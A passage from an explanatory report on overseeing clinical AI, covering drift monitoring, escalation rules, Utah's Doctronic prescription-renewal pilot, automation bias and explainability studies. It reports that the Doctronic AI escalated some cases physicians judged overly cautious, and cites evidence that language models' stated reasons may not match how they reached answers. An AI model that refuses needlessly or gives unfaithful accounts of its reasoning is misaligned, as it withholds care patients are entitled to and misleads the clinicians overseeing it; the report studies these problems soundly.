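No single figure is both early and complete, so a workable scheme has to combine several. The scheme below is for a programme that uses a fixed threshold.

| What to check | When the result is known | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people above each cut-off, by machine and software version | Days to weeks | A shift in scores, up or down |
| Clinicians' own referral rate for the same people | Weeks | Whether the patients have changed or only the scores |
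| Positive predictive value and cases found per 1,000 people | Weeks to months | More false alarms, or a large drop in detection |
| Scores for a fixed set of stored cases, after each update | The same day | A change in the AI model |
| A second reading of some cleared cases | Weeks | Missed disease that a person can see |
| Later diagnoses among cleared people | One to three years | The actual miss rate |
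| Illness at the same score in different groups | Yearly | A target that suits one group better than another |

The Aberdeen results show how quickly the first check can work if a programme separates its data by machine. At the rate before the upgrade, 223 examinations in a month should have produced about 25 recalls. In one month after the upgrade, Mia would have made 86. A combined figure for all five machines would have risen more gradually because the machines were upgraded at different times.

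Comparing the software's referrals with those of clinicians helps to explain such a change. If both refer more people, there may be more disease. In Aberdeen only the software referred more, which pointed to a technical cause. This comparison stops working once clinicians no longer read the cases that the software clears, so a programme that ends those readings needs another check.

Rescoring stored cases takes little work, but it tests only the AI model. In Aberdeen, stored images would have received the same scores as before, because they predated the upgrade to the X-ray machine.

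Reading cleared cases a second time is the only quick way to look for missed disease directly, but it takes many readings to find one missed case because the disease is so rare. In the German PRAIM study, radiologists found only one cancer in about 7,700 examinations that the software had tagged as normal, so a random sample of a few hundred would almost certainly contain none. Programmes can improve the odds by choosing cases with scores just below the cut-off. This works when the cut-off is slightly too high, but a model that relies on a shortcut can give a sick person a very low score, so part of the sample should still be random.

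The yearly comparison between groups is included because the care-management algorithm would have passed every other check if the hospital had kept using cost as its measure of need. The comparison has to use a measure other than the model's own target, such as blood tests or later diagnoses.

### Evidence on drift

Drift is a gradual or sudden change in a model's performance after it goes into use. Dutta and colleagues looked for it by recalculating their ranking measures every week for 24 weeks, and found none. Their hospitals had about 240 sepsis cases a week. The Aberdeen screening service found 450 cancers in three years, or about three a week, which is too few for a single breast screening centre to repeat this weekly check. The ranking measures also depend only on the order of the scores. If an upgrade raised every patient's score by the same amount, the measures would stay the same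 while the number of alerts rose sharply.

An alert can also change the data that people later use to judge it. The four-system study counts a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor has ordered a culture and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both, the patient may count as a case partly because of the alert, and the model looks more accurate than it is. Wong, Currey and colleagues say that this kind of drift has no standard solution. They found no change in the recorded rate of sepsis after the new version arrived. That is reassuring, but all four systems had used the old alerts for years, so the comparison would already have included any earlier effects on doctors' behaviour.

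When monitoring finds a shift, a programme needs enough new cases to set another cut-off. Aberdeen had so few cancers after the upgrade that the researchers had to supply 35 more. A single centre that finds about 150 cancers a year would need 16 months to collect the 199 sick cases in the earlier example of conformal risk control, and the manufacturer might issue another upgrade before then. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* therefore suggests a national framework with shared data for setting thresholds. Centres with the same machines and software could then pool their cases and recalibrate much sooner.

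The programme should also decide in advance what happens when a figure crosses its limit, such as having two radiologists read every examination again until the cause is known. Without such a rule, bad results may lead to little change. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version of Epic's model, according to company figures that Wong, Currey and colleagues report.

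## Escalating a case to a clinician

Monitoring can show that a whole programme is going wrong, usually after weeks or months. An escalation rule is meant to prevent errors in single cases by making the system refer the patient to a clinician instead of acting. This works only if the rule picks out the cases the system would get wrong and the clinician gets them right.

### How a system decides to hand over

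The simplest escalation rule uses the system's confidence, which is its own estimate of the chance that its decision is right. Call that chance c, and suppose a clinician's review costs k on a scale where a wrong decision costs 1. If the system acts alone, the expected cost is 1 − c, so it should hand over when

1 − c > k

If a wrong decision is 20 times as bad as having a clinician review the case, the system should refer every case in which its confidence is below 95%.

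This formula treats the clinician as someone who never makes mistakes. But a case that confuses the software may confuse the doctor too, and then the review takes up time without improving the decision. A better rule compares the two error rates for the same kind of case and hands over when

system's error rate > clinician's error rate + k

Methods that learn this comparison from data are called learning to defer. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) let a model pass cases to a human and, during training, penalised it for any mistakes the human then made.

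Suppose a clinic has the system's scores, a clinician's opinions and the true diagnoses for 3,000 past cases. The figures are invented, and the example ignores the cost of the clinician's time.

| Score (1,000 cases in each band) | System's errors | Clinician's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 10 |
| Middle | 200 | 250 |
| High | 60 | 20 |
| All | 265 | 280 |

A confidence rule refers cases with middle scores, where the system is least sure, to the clinician. This leads to 315 errors, more than the system would make alone, because the clinician does even worse than the system on those cases. Referring the cases with high scores instead leads to 225 errors.

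Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023) describe a similar method from Google researchers, CoDoC, in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*. It learns from the same three pieces of information about each past case and doesn't use the images, so a hospital could add it to software without access to that software's inner workings. On past mammograms from the UK, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than two readers with an arbitrator, at the same rate of missed cancers, and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. On tuberculosis X-rays, it reduced false positives by 5 to 15% with three of five commercial programs.

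These results come from simulations on old cases. They assume that clinicians would judge a case the same way if they knew the software had passed it to them. The error rate is that of the clinicians in the data, so a clinic with less experienced staff would need its own estimate.

A fixed list of danger signs can be used without knowing anyone's error rate. Utah, which has approved several pilots of AI prescribing, uses such a list in its agreement with the company Legion. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion's AI must pass the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, pregnancy or severe side effects, or if the patient asks for a person. An auditor can later check the conversations against the list. But the list covers only dangers that somebody anticipated, and it works only if the patient mentions the sign and the software recognises it.

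### Why confident errors get through

A rule that refers low-confidence cases to a clinician can't catch errors made with high confidence. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions, reports 99% confidence in each, and is right in 900. If it refers only decisions below 95% confidence, it refers none, and all 100 errors reach patients. LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Clinician's Veto*, warn that neural networks are systematically miscalibrated and that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, tend to be overconfident.

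Recalibration would help here, because the system would then report 90% confidence and hand over all 1,000 cases. But even a well-calibrated system can report high confidence and be wrong about particular patients. Suppose 1,000 people ask to renew a blood pressure drug. All say they feel well, but ten have unknowingly developed kidney disease that makes the drug dangerous for them. A system that has only their answers will report the same confidence for everyone. If it reports 99%, it is perfectly calibrated, but no cut-off can separate the ten from the rest.

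CoDoC has the same limitation because it uses only the score. It can learn that high scores are less reliable than they look, but it cannot distinguish between two patients with the same score. To find the ten patients, the system needs new information, such as a recent blood test. A rule requiring the test before every renewal would work regardless of the system's confidence score.

### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

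Prescription renewals are a natural place to test an AI that acts on its own. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (Mello, 2026) explains that many long-term prescriptions rarely change and that doctors often aren't paid for renewing them by email. In October 2025, Utah agreed not to enforce some of its licensing rules against Doctronic, a health technology company, so that its AI could renew prescriptions. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which all parties signed even though it is titled a draft.

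A renewal goes through these steps:

1. The patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old prescription label.
2. The system looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a national network of prescription records.
3. It asks what the drug is for, whether it works, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
4. It applies clinical guidelines and either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or escalates the case to a physician.

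The agreement lets the AI renew prescriptions for 192 drugs, from vitamins and blood pressure tablets to antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. Each renewal may be for 30, 60 or 90 days. The AI may not start a treatment, change an existing one or renew controlled substances. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported that the pilot also excludes drugs for pain management, but the agreement's list includes ibuprofen, naproxen and celecoxib.

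Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can send any renewal back to one. The system must also escalate a case automatically if it finds a more recent prescription with a different dose or schedule, conflicting information, signs of a complication from the drug, or clinical complexity above "predetermined safety thresholds". Only the first of these triggers is precise. The agreement doesn't specify the thresholds or how the system measures complexity. Doctronic must log every decision point, which would let an auditor see what the system did, but the auditor could not use the agreement to check whether it should have escalated a case.

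Physicians review less as the pilot proceeds:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Reports differ on how many cases physicians would review in the first phase. Becker's Hospital Review, citing Politico, wrote that they would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, or 2,250 across the nine classes on the drug list. The signed agreement refers to the first 250 patients "processed through the system", and Mello also describes it this way. That would average about 28 patients per class.

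If the AI recommends renewal for about 180 of 250 patients and none of those renewals is dangerous, the true rate of dangerous renewals could still be as high as 1.7%. The second phase would narrow this uncertainty considerably, but patients might already be taking the drug by the time a physician finds a mistake. In the third phase, if one renewal a month is dangerous, reviewers would need an average of ten months to find the first one with a 10% sample, or twenty months with a 5% sample.

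The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but unlike the IDx-DR trial, it sets no pass mark for moving to the next phase. Doctronic's proposal cites a study in which its AI's treatment plans matched those of human clinicians in 99.2% of 500 cases. Those were urgent-care visits, though, and company staff helped write the study.

### The first five months

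Utah published results from the first five months in May 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives them as percentages, which work out as follows for every 1,000 requests:

| AI's decision | Requests | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend renewal | 720 | 655 (91%) | 65 |
| Escalate | 280 | 193 (69%) | 87 (31%) |

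In the 65 cases, the physician wanted more information first, such as laboratory results. In the 87, the physician considered the escalation overly cautious.

Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the renewals, and the state has since started an independent review. When the first physician wanted more information, a second looked at the case and usually thought the renewal was appropriate. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either physician approved it raises agreement from 91% to 97%. But this method can only raise the figure, because nobody rechecked the renewals that the first physician had approved. The physicians also relied on the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss a problem it had not asked about.

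These results measure agreement, not patients' health. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents but also no robust evidence of benefits. Doctronic had rated the risk as minor to moderate at most in cases where its AI and physicians disagreed. Outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, though the state thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

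Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. TechTarget, however, quotes state officials as saying that overcaution is "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. The agreement doesn't specify the thresholds, so Doctronic could presumably loosen them without amending it. Anyone who loosens them should also check how many of the additional approvals are unsafe, which the 31% figure doesn't measure.

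### The dispute with the licensing board

In a letter of 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the pilot. Its members complained that they had learned of the pilot only after it went live. They also objected to treating renewals as routine paperwork. A doctor who renews a prescription is supposed to reconsider the dose, the side effects and whether the drug still works. Without that review, a patient may stay on an outdated treatment for years.

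State officials refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). They wrote that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that a physician was still approving every renewal, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it did not meet safety benchmarks. The physician's approval of every renewal is a good reason not to stop phase one, but it doesn't answer the board's objection to the later phases, in which patients would get drugs before any physician had looked at their case.

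Two weeks later, the state proposed changes in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The AI would ask anyone taking one of three blood thinners about unusual bruising, blood in the urine, planned operations and other warning signs, and any "yes" would send the case to a physician. The state also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and requiring recent laboratory results for some of the other drugs. These rules are much more specific than the "safety thresholds" in the original agreement, and they don't depend on how confident the AI is.

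The memo is less convincing on medical records. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received but not her kidney function or the notes from a recent hospital stay. The memo acknowledges that this information matters most in chronic disease, which the pilot treats. Even so, it recommends that Doctronic encourage but not require patients to share their records or speak to a physician, partly because about 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider. It adds that the drug list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet it also calls for laboratory results before patients can keep renewing apixaban, rivaroxaban, clopidogrel and chlorthalidone, all on the list.

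The state has since set up a joint working group with the board. State of Utah slides for the board report that one drug has been removed from the list, while HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports two. The original agreement, which allows one extension, was due to end on 24 October 2026 unless the state granted it. That month, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported that a physician still had to approve every renewal, so a year after the signing, the pilot had not tested an AI that renews prescriptions without that approval.

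Utah has approved other pilots with a similar structure. An app from Nolla Health has prescribed acne creams and gels since October 2026. HealthDay reports that a physician checks prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance, reviews those for the next 400 weekly after they are issued, and then reviews at least 10% each month. Nolla met the licensing board before launch, which addresses the board's complaint about consultation. The board also chose the physician who oversees the reviews, which makes them less dependent on the company.

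### What prescribers want from escalation

LaRocco and colleagues surveyed 136 American clinicians who prescribe drugs, three quarters of them physicians. Asked about a calibrated mechanism that hands over low-confidence cases, 67.4% chose the strongest answer, that they would not permit AI agents to prescribe without it. They would not necessarily permit AI prescribing with it either. Only 23.5% of respondents supported AI prescribing without a clinician's approval even for renewals of low-risk drugs for patients without complex conditions. For new prescriptions and high-risk drugs, support was 5% or less.

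Respondents also compared two AI agents with one that never escalates. On a scale from 1 (much worse for patient safety) to 5 (much better), they rated an agent with calibrated escalation 3.7 on average and one with uncalibrated escalation 2.1. So they considered an unreliable escalation rule more dangerous than none. This could be right if people who trust the rule stop checking, but the survey recorded opinions and did not test whether that happens.

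Only 5.3% of the clinicians wanted AI companies to have the main responsibility for setting the confidence threshold. No single alternative had a majority, though 59.5% in total chose a regulator, an independent clinical board or a body representing several groups. Utah's agreement, with its unpublished thresholds, seems far from what these clinicians want.

The survey also covered what a clinician should see when the AI hands over a case. In one scenario, the evidence supported several treatments without clearly favouring one. In the other, the AI had seen too few similar patients.

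| What the clinician should see | Several reasonable treatments | Too few similar patients |
|---|---|---|
| The competing options, with the AI's confidence in each | 71.0% | 36.9% |
| The patient's data, with no AI recommendation | 15.3% | 46.9% |

The difference makes sense because a list of options is useful when doctors themselves disagree, but may be no better than a guess when the AI has little experience with such patients. Respondents were still divided on the second scenario, so a system might let clinicians choose whether to see the options.

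Most respondents came from one university-associated hospital system, and clinicians with strong views may have been more likely to answer, so the exact percentages might differ elsewhere. But the opposition to unsupervised prescribing is so large that a more representative sample would probably still show a majority against it.

### Whether the clinician catches the error

Handing over a case helps only if the clinician doesn't simply accept the AI's suggestion. To test whether radiologists do, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 of them, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, to sort 50 mammograms into the standard categories of suspicion, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

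| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Least | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Most | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group, which had only five members, was wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. Suppose a system makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases and a clinician reviews every case. If the clinician corrects 46% of the errors, 27 remain, compared with 40 if the clinician corrects 20%. The experiment doesn't show how many cancers would go undetected, because choosing the wrong category doesn't always mean missing a cancer.

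Doctors trained to use AI critically can still be misled by its errors. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested such doctors in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning among Physicians Trained in AI Literacy*. According to a version of the study posted in 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan took 20 hours of training and then diagnosed six written cases, with advice from ChatGPT available. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Their diagnostic accuracy was 73%, compared with 85% for the other half. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, accuracy on those cases fell by about 28 points.

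The training did not remove the problem. It may have reduced it, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. Both groups had access to AI advice, so the trial can't show whether doctors would do better without it. It also used written cases under time pressure, which is different from looking after a patient the doctor knows.

Clinicians don't always defer to software, however. In the German PRAIM study, radiologists rejected more than half of the alerts, probably in part because they had already judged the images themselves. LaRocco and colleagues want to hide the AI's recommendation when the AI has data on too few similar patients, so that clinicians likewise form their own opinion from the patient's data, although this takes longer than approving a suggestion.

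The physicians in Utah's first phase review renewals that the AI has already recommended, so automation bias may explain some of their 91% agreement with it. The state could measure this by adding test cases with a known fault, such as a patient on apixaban who reports blood in her urine, and counting how many the reviewers stop. It would make sense to do this before the second phase, when physicians no longer approve renewals before patients get the drug.

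## What explanations of single decisions add

Radiologists often accept an AI's suggestion even when it is wrong, and an explanation of the individual decision might help them notice the mistake. For this to work, the explanation must match how the system produced its output, and the clinician must be able to use it to tell right outputs from wrong ones. Researchers have tested both conditions, with mixed results.

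### An additive model, step by step

Some models need no separate explanation because a person can read the calculation. In an invented example, a model estimates a woman's risk of a disease from her age and one blood marker, and a programme refers everyone whose risk is 10% or more. The model works in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of disease divided by the chance of no disease. Everyone starts at −4. This woman's age adds 0.8 and her marker adds 1.5, which makes −1.7. A standard formula turns the total L into a risk:

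risk = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᴸ)

| What the model counts | Log-odds | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Neither age nor marker | −4.0 | 1.8% |
| Age only | −3.2 | 3.9% |
| Marker only | −2.5 | 7.6% |
| Age and marker | −1.7 | 15.4% |

The programme refers the woman because her risk, 15.4%, is above the cut-off. The clinician can see that without the marker her risk would be 3.9%, too low for a referral. This is useful if the clinician knows something that isn't in the model's inputs. For example, if an infection can also raise the marker and the woman had one last week, the clinician can repeat the blood test before sending her for a biopsy.

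But the list of contributions doesn't show whether 1.5 is the right weight for the marker, which can only be checked against outcomes from many patients. If the right weight were 1.0, her risk would be just under 10% and the programme should not have referred her, yet the explanation would look just as convincing. The list also leaves out anything the model doesn't use, such as her family history, and doesn't explain why the cut-off is 10%.

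Generalised additive models add up a contribution from each variable, and each contribution usually follows a curve. *Using Interpretable Machine Learning to Identify Baseline Predictive Factors of Remission*, a study of Crohn's disease, used these curves to find the value at which each variable starts to add risk. *Auditable unit-aware thresholds in symbolic regression via logistic-gated operators* describes a formula for intensive-care patients that contains cut-offs, including a blood lactate level above 3.4 mmol/L and more than 18.6 breaths a minute. The cut-offs are in clinical units, so a doctor can compare them with textbook values.

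### Explanations of opaque models

Deep networks that read images have no such short list of contributions. Babic, Gerke and colleagues warned in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021) that explanations of opaque models usually come from a second algorithm, which fits a simpler function to the model's outputs. This function can only approximate the model, so the explanation may not give the actual reasons for an output. The paper therefore calls what a doctor gains from such an explanation "ersatz understanding".

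Feature contributions are one product of this approach. A popular method, SHAP, calculates how much each input adds, averaged over every order in which the inputs could be added. Suppose the clinician in the example could see only the four risks in the table and not the formula. The marker adds 11.5 percentage points if the model already counts age and 5.8 if it doesn't, so SHAP credits it with the average, 8.7 points. Age gets 5.0 points in the same way. Together, the two figures account for the whole rise from 1.8% to 15.4%, although the model didn't calculate the risk by adding them. With 20 inputs there are about a million combinations to compare, so software often estimates the averages.

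A counterfactual describes a change to the input that would have changed the result. In the example, the programme would not have referred the woman if her marker had added 1.0 instead of 1.5. Developers can check such a statement by running the changed data through the real model, so it can be exactly true of the model's behaviour, though it covers only one alternative. It doesn't mean that lowering the marker with a drug would lower her risk of disease. For scans, a second AI model has to draw the altered image, and Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) caution in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* that there is little guarantee that such images are medically plausible.

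Heat maps are the most common explanation for medical images. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, and 20 of these used Grad-CAM, a heat-map method. Such methods typically calculate how sensitive the output is to small changes in each part of the image, or in the network's internal summary of it, and colour the most influential areas. The heat map roughly summarises the network's calculation and, like the marks in mammography software, gives only a location.

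In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) defend explanations against most of these criticisms but accept this one. If a map highlights a kidney, they point out, the doctor can't know whether the network recognised the kidney or reacted to something else in the same place. Named items in a patient's record are easier to judge. A doctor who learns that body weight and blood sugar drove a prediction can consider whether that makes sense for this patient, and may notice that the model treated a worrying laboratory result as harmless.

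Another approach is to have the system produce an intermediate result that people can read. In 2018, DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London published a system with two networks. One turns a three-dimensional eye scan into a map of the tissues, including signs of disease. The other uses the map to recommend how urgently the patient needs a referral. Because the recommendation is calculated from the map, a doctor who sees fluid on the map where the scan has none knows the recommendation used a false finding. But each network is still opaque, so if the map is correct and the recommendation is strange, the doctor can't find out why.

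Nicolson and colleagues tested a model with a different readable step. The model estimates the age of a fetus by comparing parts of an ultrasound image with parts of its training images. A clinician can look at the matching parts, but the network may measure similarity differently than she does.

Language models can explain an answer in ordinary sentences, either before or after giving it. These explanations are easier to read than any other kind, but harder to connect to the model's calculation. The model produces them the same way it produces any other text, so they may describe what influenced the answer or merely sound like good medical reasoning.

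### Tests of faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if it matches what drives the model's output. One test for heat maps replaces the network's learned settings with random numbers and draws the map again. If the map hardly changes, it can't be showing what the network learned. Nicolson and colleagues cite research that found many heat-map methods produce explanations that don't depend on the model they are meant to explain. They also cite evidence that explanations are poor at revealing misleading clues a model has picked up.

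Heat maps are also worse at locating abnormalities than networks built for that purpose, according to other research that Nicolson and colleagues cite. This matters to a doctor who uses the map to find a tumour, but it is weak evidence that the maps misrepresent how the model reached its decision, because a faithful map should highlight the wrong place if the model relies on a shortcut. The maps in the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues did this, but the researchers had trained that network to recognise hospitals and already knew what kind of clue to look for.

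Stability is easier to check. Babic and colleagues warn that changing a few pixels can produce a very different explanation, and Cinà and colleagues note that different methods may disagree about the same output. When two maps of the same X-ray highlight different areas, at least one is a poor guide for the doctor. The doctor usually sees only one map and can't tell whether it is a poor one.

To test a language model's stated reasons, a researcher can add a hint to the case that changes the model's diagnosis, then check whether the reasons mention it. If they don't, they omit something that determined the answer. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that language models' explanations may not reflect how the models reached their decisions, which makes the explanations little help in checking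 the reasoning. A doctor can still check the medical facts in such an explanation. If it mentions a fracture and the scan shows none, the doctor has found an error, whether or not that claim influenced the diagnosis.

### Heat maps and a biased model

A randomised experiment published in JAMA in 2023 tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty model. In it, 457 US hospital clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing trouble. As University of Michigan IHPI's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes, they saw real cases with an AI's ratings, and half of the clinicians also saw heat maps of the chest X-rays. For some cases, the researchers used deliberately biased models.

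Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how far the AI's ratings raised or lowered that figure, in percentage points.

| | Rating alone | Rating and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, the heat maps made a difference of 2.3 points (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2), which could be due to chance. Even a gain of 7.2 points would have made up for less than two thirds of the harm. The heat maps also appear to have helped about as much with the standard model as with the biased one. If they had enabled clinicians to recognise the bias, they should have helped much more with the biased model.

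The experiment used written cases, and clinicians might look more carefully at a heat map when a real patient is waiting. But it directly tested whether doctors who can see an AI's reasons will catch its errors, and it found little evidence that heat maps, the common form of explanation for X-rays, help them do so.

### Prediction alone or with an explanation

To find out what an explanation adds, researchers have to compare it with the same prediction without an explanation. A comparison with doctors working alone would also count the benefit of the prediction. Three studies illustrate the difference:

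| Task | Doctors alone | With prediction | With explanation too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of a fetus, average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Brain scans, share correct | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Melanoma, balanced accuracy | not compared | 79.9% | 82.7% |

In two studies, most of the clinicians' improvement came from the AI's prediction, and the further gain from the explanation was not statistically significant. Nicolson and colleagues studied fetal age with ten clinicians. In the other study, summarised by Ud Din and colleagues, 35 neurosurgeons used heat maps with brain scans.

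The melanoma result, measured in balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity), did reach significance (p = 0.013). It comes from *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, a 2025 study of 76 dermatologists. An earlier study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found no significant gain from explanations (p = 0.34), although AI predictions alone raised accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%. Good explanations may therefore help in this field, but the benefit is small and inconsistent.

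An average can also hide large differences between people. In the 2025 melanoma study, 34 dermatologists did better with explanations, 20 did worse, and 22 did equally well. One participant in the study of fetal age agreed with 49% of the model's predictions before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, while another went from 97% to 69%. Nicolson and colleagues looked for a factor, such as age or experience, that would predict who would benefit, and found none.

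### Reasons from a language model

Written reasons had a larger effect in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with scans. Some radiologists worked without AI. The others saw one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, an older language model: a diagnosis with little or no justification, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Those who saw the reasoning were right 7.2 percentage points more often than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no justification (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2).

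Part of this gain may come from better diagnoses. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to reason step by step, it got 16 of the 20 cases right instead of 15. Among cases where all formats were equally right or equally wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect. Spitzer and colleagues reply that this comparison excludes cases where the advice mattered more, and that another analysis still shows a benefit from the reasoning after adjusting for whether GPT-4's output was correct.

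The results give little support to the suggestion that the reasoning helped radiologists spot GPT-4's mistakes. Radiologists adopted a wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time when it came with reasoning, and between 25.0% and 30.6% of the time when it came alone. They were least critical of the list of five diagnoses, following its top suggestion in 63.3% to 80.0% of the cases where that suggestion was wrong.

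The radiologists also don't seem to have checked the reasoning closely. They accepted correct diagnoses 94.0% of the time when the reasoning contained errors and 90.8% of the time when it was right. GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists, so anything that made them agree with it more often would probably have raised their accuracy. An instruction to accept its answer might have had the same effect.

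Other results are less favourable. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw only an AI's predictions relied more on the right ones than on the wrong ones. Adding a language model's explanations made people rely more on both, and the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions, so decisions were no more accurate on average. Digital Health Insights describes a study in which clinicians improved by 17.7% with a language model's explanations and by 25.8% with the basic prediction, but the difference was not statistically significant. The clinicians did, however, resist explanations that contradicted their own judgement.

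### Trust and over-reliance

Clinicians generally like explanations, and 24 of the 33 studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review that measured trust directly found that explanations increased it. Only six studies directly tested safety, for instance by including cases the model had got wrong, and only two of those found a benefit. In one of the others, clinicians accepted 86% of the deliberately wrong outputs. In another, with 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer, more detailed explanations reduced accuracy.

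More trust is an improvement only when the system deserves it. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* makes this point and cites a systematic review in which explanations sometimes raised clinicians' trust, sometimes lowered it and sometimes had no effect. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 57 studies, found 11 in which clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence. But some of those 11 still reported over-reliance, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or time was short, and both conditions could easily occur together in a busy screening clinic.

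Clinicians may also ignore a prediction that comes with an explanation. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which 45 emergency physicians received predictions with heat maps during their normal work. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses.

The review counts 23 of 34 studies as showing a positive effect on clinical decisions. That figure probably overstates what explanations contribute, because some of the studies compare explained AI with no AI at all. The 23 include the study of neurosurgeons, in which nearly all of the improvement came from the prediction. Ud Din and colleagues rate only eight of the studies they reviewed as having a low risk of bias. A 2026 meta-analysis of explainable decision support found that studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains.

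Experiments that use only correct advice also give optimistic results. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* acknowledges this limitation. If the advice is always right, any explanation that makes clinicians agree with it more often also makes them more accurate, even if it would make them accept wrong advice just as readily.

Some designs seem to help clinicians resist the AI's errors. The two studies that found a safety benefit both tested designs meant to prevent over-reliance. One made it harder to accept the AI's answer quickly, and the other gave contrasting explanations instead of only reasons supporting that answer. Two studies are not much evidence, but it makes sense that an explanation designed to help people doubt an output would be safer than one designed to justify it.

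### The pneumonia model

The best evidence for transparency comes from people who examined a whole model instead of its explanation for one patient. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues reported that a readable model had learned to predict a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who had asthma. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) describes the same pattern in an additive model trained on records from 78 American hospitals. In this model, with the other recorded risk factors held equal, a history of asthma reduced the odds of death by 20% and chronic lung disease reduced them by 18%.

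Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but a model may predict a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who have it. This is probably because doctors treat these patients sooner and more aggressively, so fewer of them die. Suppose a hospital admitted everyone with a predicted risk of at least 10% and sent the rest home. If asthma lowered a patient's predicted risk from 11% to 9%, the rule would send her home because she has asthma.

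A test on past patients would not reveal this problem, because asthma patients in the records did die less often, so a model that gives them low risk scores is accurate. The harm would begin only when a hospital used the scores to withhold the treatment that had kept these patients alive. Conformal calibration would not help either, because patients who no longer get that treatment don't resemble the calibration cases.

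Lengerich and colleagues found that the pattern does not depend on the type of model, so a neural network trained on the same records would probably learn it too. In an additive model, anyone can see that asthma contributes about −0.22 to the log-odds. Developers can then edit the model, or the hospital can adopt a rule that every pneumonia patient with asthma sees a doctor. Cinà and colleagues consider explanations useful before a trial begins, because developers can still discard a model that makes no medical sense.

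The method depends on what the reader already knows. Doctors recognise that a protective effect of asthma is absurd, but a wrong weight for an unfamiliar blood protein might look reasonable to them. The method is also much harder to apply to images, because the inputs are pixels and doctors don't know how much weight a pixel should have.

### Treatment cut-offs at round numbers

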